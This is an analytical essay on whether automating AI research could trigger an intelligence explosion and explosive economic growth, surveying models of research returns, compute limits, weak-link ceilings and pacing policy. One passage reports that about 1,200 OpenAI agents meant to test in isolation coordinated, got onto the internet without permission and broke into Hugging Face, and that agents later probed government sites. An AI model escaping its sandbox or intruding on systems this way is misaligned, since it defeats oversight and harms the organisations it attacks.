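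The condition about bottlenecks is a big one, and the estimates are weak. Other published estimates of r are 0.83 for computer chess (range 0.53 to 1.12) and 1.2 for computer vision (range 0.4 to 3.6). Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21). Language models are the most relevant case and have the most favorable estimate, but the ranges for chess and vision include values on both sides of the threshold.

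Those estimates also come from a time when research teams grew a few-fold each year. The standard equation applies the same λ to a workforce thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, arguing that additional researchers help only if they can split the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. A thousand researchers can test a thousand separate ideas, but they can't do much with an idea that depends on an unfinished experiment. If this objection is right, suddenly adding millions of AI researchers would speed up progress by less than the calculation above suggests. The essay still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

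### More capable or just cheaper

The equation assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for a few good ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students would have done the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The loop accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

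If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61, which means that automating half of them raises output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labor. If only capability improves, the limit is the total supply of human and AI labor. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough chips for the equivalent of 1,000 more can do at most 2,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks AI can do.

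Each side has its own return, and both have to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.86 means that research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year. In the second line, 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of METR's time horizon since 2023, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more compute. The 1.31 describes how work hours are spread over short and long tasks. At that value, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work people were still doing.

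Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in another 37 percent, and only capability did in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges. The more useful result is that efficiency is usually the weaker side, and researchers have also measured it less well. One estimate of efficiency growth, based on the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance, is 1.17 a year. Another, which counts only the gains that don't depend on using more compute, is 0.09. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

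The capability estimate is much less certain than it looks. It assumes that the 96 tasks in METR's tests represent AI research, but none of them takes longer than about 16 hours, and research projects can last months. If real research has a larger share of very long tasks, AI automates it more slowly. But the capability return is still about 1.4 at the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for the spread of task lengths, with everything else unchanged. The approach also counts a superhuman researcher only as a cheaper one, so it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to work on.

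### Whether today's loop sustains itself

Most of this concerns a future in which AI does all or nearly all research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency

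Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, which means about 15 percent more research for each point.

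The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded. To meet the threshold over the same period, AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive.

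Even 9 percent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make research as a whole four times as fast. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and Anthropic's self-reported figure would exceed it. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The calculation therefore suggests that the loop is unlikely to sustain itself today, but doesn't rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far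 more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues are more confident and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at most work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Computers are good at optimization problems whose answers they can check quickly, and much of AI research consists of such problems. AI could therefore get very good at making training more efficient while its judgment in law or management barely improved. Faster AI research might then do little to shorten Davidson's takeoff, which ends only when AI can do all cognitive work.

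Acceleration may also come in spurts. If the low-level code that runs a model uses only half of what a chip can do, AI can at most double its speed. If two parts of a training process use a lot of compute and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute used. The loop could therefore pass the threshold for a year and then fall back below it.

### The compute objection

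AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Suppose a laboratory suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, and that labor and experiments are equally important. If the two are easy to substitute for each other (σ = 2 in the formula from the first section), research output rises about 270-fold. If they are hard to substitute (σ = 0.5), output less than doubles, because the new researchers spend most of their time waiting for results.

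This is the strongest reason to doubt a software explosion, but there is little evidence on it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how laboratories changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. Their estimates ranged from no substitution at all to easy substitution, depending on how they set up the problem. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

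Much depends on how large experiments have to be. Better algorithms let the same chips train more models of a given quality, so if small experiments are good enough, software progress relaxes the compute limit by itself. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, each generation needs bigger experiments and the limit stays. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI could discover better ways of doing so.

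Progress in algorithms may also depend on growth in training compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that would have helped at any size contributed only about 2.6. If new algorithms help mainly when training runs grow, millions of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have much less to find than past progress suggests.

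Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. They also offer the counterargument that laboratories expected compute to grow, so they had little reason to look for algorithms other than those that work well at large scale. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would look for other kinds of improvements. That is plausible, but nobody knows yet whether those improvements exist.

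The objection that experiments limit research is much stronger against a software explosion on fixed chips than against a three-year takeoff. Laboratories would keep adding chips during those three years, and current growth is already close to the required speed. If the objection is right, AI progress would continue at a pace that depends on how fast compute grows.

### When chips and the economy join in

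AI could improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one aids the others, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

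A grid of numbers makes this easier to see. Each number is the percentage by which the yearly gains in one sector rise when another sector, or the sector itself, improves by 1 percent. These values are invented for the example:

| | Software improves by 1% | Hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gains in software rise by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Yearly gains in hardware rise by | 0.4% | 0.5% |

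Software can't accelerate its own growth alone, because improving it by 1 percent raises its yearly gains by only 0.8 percent. For hardware, the figure is only 0.5 percent. But if software improves by 1 percent and hardware by 0.76 percent, yearly gains rise by 1.03 percent in software (0.8 + 0.3 × 0.76) and 0.78 percent in hardware (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.76). Both gains grow by slightly more than the sectors themselves, so growth accelerates. In general, this happens when the largest eigenvalue of the grid, a measure of its combined strength, exceeds 1, and here it is 1.03.

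In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of other research leads to a singularity within six years, where the equations give infinite output. This means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. The result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

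*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, puts about a 50 percent chance on the software loop sustaining acceleration by itself, 65 percent on the loop through better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80 percent on the loop through making more chips. It draws on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so it is not an independent check. The loop with the highest odds is also the slowest. Because it runs through new factories, it could eventually produce explosive growth and still contribute little within three years.

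### How short a round can get

In the example with r at 1.5, each round is about a fifth shorter than the one before. Infinitely many such rounds add up to 58 months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite before the end of the fifth year. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a more extreme version in 1985. If AI researchers work on doubling computer speeds and run on the faster computers themselves, the first doubling might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, so that infinitely many doublings would be finished after four years.

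Ord argues that standard models leave out the time each round of the feedback loop takes, because they treat improvement as continuous. Someone has to design, train and install a new system before it can help with the next, and Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink toward zero, fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. A singularity is impossible if each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the improvement per round.

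Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. It never becomes infinite, but that would make little practical difference.

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so it is realistic to assume a minimum time between model generations. Laboratories can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear by how much. Ord expects progress to be exponential at human speed, then to accelerate as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off near some limit.

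A minimum time per round has a limited effect on a three-year takeoff, because it changes the end of the process far more than the time needed to cross a finite gap. If no round in the example could take less than three months, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.5 years instead of 4.6. Ord also notes that AI progress could be dangerously fast without explosive growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

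His argument does make an explosion harder to recognize. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent is faster than exponential, but it would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued. Data from a limited period can't show which kind of curve growth is following. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth began to slow by about 1970.

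### Automation inside the laboratories

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic says that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Code is only one part of research, so Anthropic also sorted its model research into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. The share of this work that AI does with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures are hard to check because Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only totals.

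OpenAI says that AI assists practically every part of the company. It announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It had earlier reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't move that many scarce chips to coding unless it expected a large benefit, so this shift may be better evidence of AI's usefulness than engineers' opinions of their own productivity.

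None of these figures measures speed. If AI had fully taken over 26 percent of research and people had moved to the remaining work, Davidson's formula would give a speed-up of 1.35 to 2.5 times. The true effect is probably near the lower end or below it, because people still supervise the work and chips for experiments are limited.

AI systems have had mixed results on tests of research ability. They generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. When Anthropic compared AI with its researchers on deciding what to do next in a project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at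 a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops accept much weaker papers than the main conferences do.

Outside evidence on productivity is more sobering. A METR trial in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Later models are far better, and METR's 2026 survey found gains, but those gains were self-reported.

Overall AI progress shows no sign of a large speed-up either. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady pace since late 2024, while AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. If automation had doubled the pace of AI progress, the index would probably have risen faster. AI may have kept progress from slowing as ideas became harder to find, but that would still put the feedback loop near or below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

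### Slowing down on purpose

These models don't account for the possibility that people will choose to slow down. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete a security test in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

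A two-week pause would barely delay a three-year takeoff. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, two weeks of growth adds about 9 percent, while the gap to be closed is 10,000-fold. The delay would be even smaller if rivals kept going or the company's researchers kept working on algorithms during the pause. A pause late in takeoff would hold back much more progress. At ten times today's pace, two weeks would bring as much progress as 20 weeks do now.

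A pacing policy would target the growth rate directly. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise each month, mandatory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency because it is the weaker side of the loop. At the baseline estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent a software explosion, however fast capability improved.

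Preventing an explosion would stop progress from accelerating by itself, but at the current pace takeoff would still take only about four years. For takeoff to last ten years, effective compute could grow no more than 2.5-fold a year, so governments would also have to limit the growth of training compute or slow the algorithmic progress that comes from human research.

Enforcement would be difficult, because most of the relevant work happens inside companies before they release anything. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms improve. They also want governments to prepare their responses in advance, since an explosion could happen faster than laws can be passed. Regulators would first need better measurements, because the 95 percent range for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A regulator who wanted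 to bring the return just below 1 could not currently tell whether it was already below 1 or needed to fall by more than half.

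## How automation turns into economic growth, and what limits it

Even if AI learns to do all cognitive work within three years, output may grow much more slowly than AI's abilities, because GDP also depends on things that AI doesn't make cheaper. But the case for explosive growth (at least 30 percent a year) follows from a small change to the standard textbook model.

### When investment can buy workers

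A common version of that model is

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is capital, L is labor and A is productivity. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32 percent, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines. An economy that saves a fixed share of its income therefore stops growing sooner or later, unless its population or its productivity grows. Doubling capital and labor together would double output, but no investor can order more people.

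If machines can do everything that workers do, the model becomes output = B × K, where B is the yearly output from a dollar of capital. Returns no longer diminish, and

growth rate = savings rate × B − depreciation rate

Suppose that a dollar of capital yields 33 cents a year, people save 24 percent of their income, and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. The economy then grows 3 percent a year. This growth would continue indefinitely even without new technology or a larger population, but it is no faster than growth today. For 30 percent growth at the same savings rate, a dollar of capital would have to yield $1.46 a year, paying for itself in about eight months. The argument for explosive growth therefore also depends on AI workers being cheap or technology continuing to improve.

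A similar feedback loop may have accelerated growth in the past. Davidson's 2021 study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, argues that for 10,000 years higher output led to more people, capital and technology. More people then produced more ideas and output, so growth accelerated. In the late 19th century, richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the link from output to labor. AI could restore that link because a richer economy could pay for more AI workers.

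### Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe three ways in which AI could raise growth about tenfold.

The first combines AI labor with better technology. For the US economy as a whole, they take the return to research to be about 0.32, far below the estimates for AI software in the previous section. At that return, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If doubling capital also doubles output directly, the two effects together multiply output by 2.5. The extra output can be invested in a still larger increase in inputs, so growth accelerates. This happens as long as the exponent on capital is above 0.68, so growth can accelerate even if output depends partly on land and other inputs that nobody can produce. If those inputs earned 10 percent of income, for example, the exponent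 would be 0.9.

Their second driver needs no technical progress at all. Investors simply build digital workers. Ignoring depreciation, their result amounts to

growth rate = 30% × savings rate × (150,000 / cost of one AI worker in dollars)^0.7

They estimate the cost of an AI worker from the computation done by the human brain. If the brain performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, hardware for that much computation cost about $15,000 when they wrote. At that price, a savings rate of 20 percent produces 30 percent growth. Growth falls to 11 percent if an AI worker costs $60,000, and to 6 percent if it costs $150,000.

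The brain estimate is extremely uncertain, and it excludes the cost of a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that AI workers and other capital depreciate at rates far below 30 percent a year. If chips last only five years, the economy has to replace about 20 percent of them each year. With 5 percent depreciation on other capital, the same $15,000 worker and 20 percent savings rate then give growth of about 15 percent, which would still be extraordinary but is only half the threshold for explosive growth.

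The third driver is a temporary surge in growth. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, automating many tasks in less than ten years could cause explosive growth for a while, even if people still have to do the remaining tasks. This driver matters most for a three-year takeoff because it needs neither full automation nor decades of compounding.

Erdil and Besiroglu put roughly even odds on widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They consider nine objections and criticize many of them for lacking numbers. Someone who objects that land is scarce, for example, must also show that the scarcity would limit growth before it reached 30 percent. They give more weight to objections about regulation and about the supply of energy and other inputs that are slow to expand. In 2021, Davidson gave explosive growth this century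 a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

The economist Matt Clancy is more skeptical. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes him as saying that 20 percent growth for ten years would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade. He doubts that models built for ordinary growth still work under such different conditions. Besiroglu replied, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, that growth has sped up about this much before and that poorer countries have often managed double-digit growth while catching up. But those countries could copy technology that others had already developed. Their experience is good evidence that an economy can build factories and cities very quickly, but much weaker evidence of how fast it can invent.

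### Growth in Epoch AI's simulation

*GATE* (2025) describes a model that connects these mechanisms to AI development. Investment buys compute and research, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, part of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximize people's consumption over time.

In the model from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year under the default settings when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. The model's builders were surprised to see effects this large so far from full automation. The model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that tasks substitute easily.

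It does depend on the planner, who knows in advance how much compute each level of automation will take and counts every benefit of new research. Real investors don't know the compute requirements for certain, and their competitors collect part of the benefit of their research. *GATE* has an optional setting for each of these differences. One makes investors uncertain about how compute translates into automation and lets them learn as results come in. The other makes them undervalue research whose benefits go to others. Both tend to reduce early investment and so slow growth. The model also makes it costly to expand capital quickly.

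Some of *GATE*'s remaining simplifications matter a lot for a three-year takeoff. It has no separate category for physical work, and it ignores shortages of training data. Its growth figures are therefore better for seeing what a given speed of automation implies than for forecasting growth in a particular year.

### The ceiling from weak links

Weak links, the tasks that AI has not improved, limit how much output can rise. Suppose that people initially do all tasks and divide their time equally among them. A share s of the tasks then becomes free and unlimited, and the people who did them move at once to the remaining ones. Each remaining task now gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor. The free tasks also stop holding back the rest, which multiplies output by a further (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Together,

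largest possible rise in output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

This formula gives Davidson's limits for automated research, 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, when σ is 0 and about 0.67, respectively. The percentages in the table are yearly growth rates if the whole rise takes three years.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× (8%) | 1.4× (11%) | 1.56× (16%) |
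| 50% | 2× (26%) | 2.7× (39%) | 4× (59%) |
| 80% | 5× (71%) | 10× (115%) | 25× (192%) |

Growth can still be rapid during takeoff despite weak links. Even if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, automating half of them in three years could raise growth to 26 percent a year. If automation then stops, output stays at its new level and growth falls back.

Most of what the example leaves out would lower these figures. An insurance clerk can't quickly become a nurse, and twice as many builders need twice as many tools and building sites. The chips and electricity that AI uses also cost money. But AI that can do half of all work would probably also speed up research and make the other half more productive, which would raise the figures.

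The result depends especially on whether displaced workers find other work. With σ at 0.3 and half of tasks automated, output rises 2.7-fold if they all do, but only 1.35-fold if none do. Over three years, those increases amount to annual growth of 39 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which nobody moves, and first applies it to software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the same example and adds that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that slow changes in organizations and politics can also hold output back.

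The software example measures only the value of doing today's software tasks at no cost. If software cost nothing to produce, it could also automate tasks in accounting or logistics that nobody now counts as software, and that would make s much larger than 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti's second example is closer to Davidson's takeoff. Labor earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. With σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by less than 20 percent if AI made cognitive work unlimited. The next table extends the example by letting cognitive workers move into physical work, assuming they do it as well as existing physical workers.

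| What happens besides free cognitive work (σ = 0.3) | Rise in output | Growth per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1.19× | 6% |
| Cognitive workers move to physical work | 1.48× | 14% |
| They move, and the capital stock doubles | 2.38× | 34% |

The same AI can therefore produce either 6 percent or 34 percent growth. The higher figure is hard to believe within three years, because doubling the capital stock would take well over half of the economy's output in that time.

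### When automation leads to steady growth

Machines have taken over tasks for two centuries without making growth explode. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones explain how this is possible. They start with Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, in which labor does each task until it is automated and capital does it afterward. Zeira set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1, so automation raises capital's share of income, which speeds up growth. If productivity grows 1 percent a year, long-run output per person grows 2 percent a year when labor earns half of income and 4 percent when it earns a quarter.

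Historically, though, labor's share of income has been much more stable than this model implies. Aghion and colleagues explain this with economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with rapid productivity growth often come to account for a smaller share of spending. Farming, for example, became far more productive and is now a small part of rich economies. When σ is below 1, automation keeps shifting tasks from labor to capital, but falling prices shrink each automated task's share of income. The two effects can balance, and growth is then limited by tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

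In this case, the ceiling formula implies that if machines take over a small fraction θ of people's remaining tasks each year, growth is about θ/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2.4 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require automating about 17 percent of them each year, with compounding, or ten times the share.

Full automation changes the outcome because no slow human tasks are left. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In the milder one, growth accelerates without limit but output is always finite. This can happen if machines produce all goods and technology keeps improving. In the other, the equations give infinite output at a finite date, which can happen when machines also do all the research and its returns don't diminish too fast. If people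 always have to do even a few essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at those.

Davidson's 100%-AI does not have to be able to do physical work, so a three-year takeoff could end with people still carrying, installing and repairing things. Whether growth then explodes depends on how quickly robots can take over that work.

### What 70 years of automation imply

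Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth. In their model, the moment when a machine replaces a worker adds nothing to productivity. A firm makes the switch when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing on the first day. The gains come afterward, because machines keep improving while people get better at a given task only very slowly. This gives

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

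Annual TFP growth in US private business since 1950 breaks down roughly as 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. The baseline, −0.1, combines improvement by people with all other sources of productivity growth. Machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and this gap accounts for practically all TFP growth.

They then estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines improved just as fast, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Even very fast progress on a fixed set of tasks adds little to growth, because those tasks soon account for hardly any of the economy's costs. For example, a computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

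The estimate rests on a weak measurement. Nobody has recorded which tasks firms automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge when machines took them over. Its answers imply that automation rose from 33 percent of tasks in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic and their numbers preliminary.

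Their value of 0.3 for σ has better support. Most studies find that capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other, with recent estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model those estimates are an upper limit for σ, because firms can also respond to changing costs by automating more tasks.

They project growth in two ways:

| | Machines improve as they have across private business | All machines improve as computers have |
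|---|---|---|
| Advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In both projections automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for the strength of this loop:

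strength = (0.5% + share of remaining tasks automated per year / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Growth eventually explodes if the strength is above 1. The strength is about 1 for private business, where automation takes over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and about 2 for computers, where it takes over 4 percent. The private business result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Setting σ to 0.5 and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the strength to 1.3. The finding that growth accelerates slowly at first is much more secure than the claim that private business falls just short of exploding. Even in the computer projection, growth takes decades to explode because the shrinking set of human tasks keeps slowing it.

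Neither projection includes anything like a three-year takeoff. If cognitive tasks make up half of the work people still do, automating them all in three years means automating about 21 percent of the remaining tasks each year, five times the rate in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti give good reasons to expect modest effects for decades if AI resembles past automation in the economy as a whole. Someone who expects a three-year takeoff disagrees that AI will resemble past automation, but could still accept their whole model of weak links.

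In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) uses an earlier draft of their work to illustrate the divide between the two groups, and attributes much of that divide to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Judging by these numbers, the assumed speed of automation matters at least as much.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are harder to answer because they accept that AI's abilities are exploding. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast, and Moll has bet money against very fast US growth. They agree that a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth, but object that it does so only under five assumptions,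 all of which would have to hold in practice.

First, AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. If it transforms programming but not construction or nursing, double-digit growth can't last long. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* finds the optimists vague on this point. They expect AI to speed up robotics research, but progress in robotics may depend less on intelligence than on slow experiments in the real world. The optimists can reply that the whole economy doesn't have to change at once. In *GATE*, automating 30 percent of tasks is enough for growth above 20 percent. This reply works for a burst of growth, but only if firms use the AI and displaced workers find other work.

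The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Coey (2025) imagines an economy that produces only code and housing, in which programming becomes ever more productive but building houses does not. Overall growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending, and code's share falls toward zero as code gets cheaper. The next table adds numbers to this example, assuming that each good starts with half of spending, programmers' productivity doubles every year, workers move freely between the two sectors, and σ is 0.5.

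| Year | Share of spending on code | Growth rate at that time | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 15% | 11% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 3.8 |

Output can never exceed 4, the ceiling when half of all tasks are automated, no matter how productive programmers become. Growth is still in double digits for the first five years. Moll and Imas's second assumption is therefore essential for lasting growth but less important for a short surge. The assumption may also fail more slowly than in the example if AI creates new products that people want to buy.

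Some human work may stay valuable because people prefer that a human does it. Many parents would want a human kindergarten teacher even if a machine taught just as well. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often underrates AI that could do whatever a person does. The preference could still slow growth without being universal. If rich consumers spend most of their extra income on a fixed supply of human attention, they mostly bid up its price.

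Third, someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass automation takes income away from the people who buy mass-produced goods. Investment could replace some of the lost consumer spending, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model a large part of output consists of more AI workers and machines rather than consumer goods. But firms will only build these if they expect to sell what the machines eventually make.

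The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. The direct damage would have to be enormous to cancel explosive growth. A single attack that permanently removed 5 percent of output would lower average annual growth over three years from 30 percent to about 28. Fear of attacks could matter more if it made banks, hospitals and power companies delay using AI. Rebuilding after an attack can make growth look fast, but Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this by counting growth as explosive only if output exceeds its earlier peak by 30 percent.

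The last assumption is that automated research makes technology improve explosively. Some models suggest that this takes little automation. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks across the economy, but its model sets σ at 1, which leaves out weak links. With σ well below 1, the remaining human tasks in research and production would hold progress back much longer.

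A one-time wave of automation can produce double-digit growth for a few years without any acceleration in technology, as the ceiling table shows, and so can Erdil and Besiroglu's cheap digital workers. Moll and Imas therefore overstate their case when they say that such growth needs all five assumptions. Without better technology, though, growth would fade as the wave ended, or continue only as long as investors could keep adding machines at low cost.

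Their strongest point, which concerns the first two assumptions together, is that growth in the next few years depends on how much of today's spending AI can affect, and much of that spending goes to physical work, housing and personal services. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises a more distant limit, quoting the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has the resources to produce 30 times today's output in anything like its present form. That limit wouldn't matter in a three-year takeoff, since even 50 percent annual growth for three years would only multiply output by about 3.4.

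### What GDP would miss

GDP values goods and services at their market prices, so it can miss much of the benefit when something becomes free. Suppose a family spends $2,000 a year on tutoring, switches to a free AI tutor that is just as good, and spends the money on a holiday. Its total spending hasn't changed, so real GDP rises only if statisticians treat the AI tutor as the same service at a price of zero. If they treat it as a different service, they record less tutoring and more travel, even though the family now has both.

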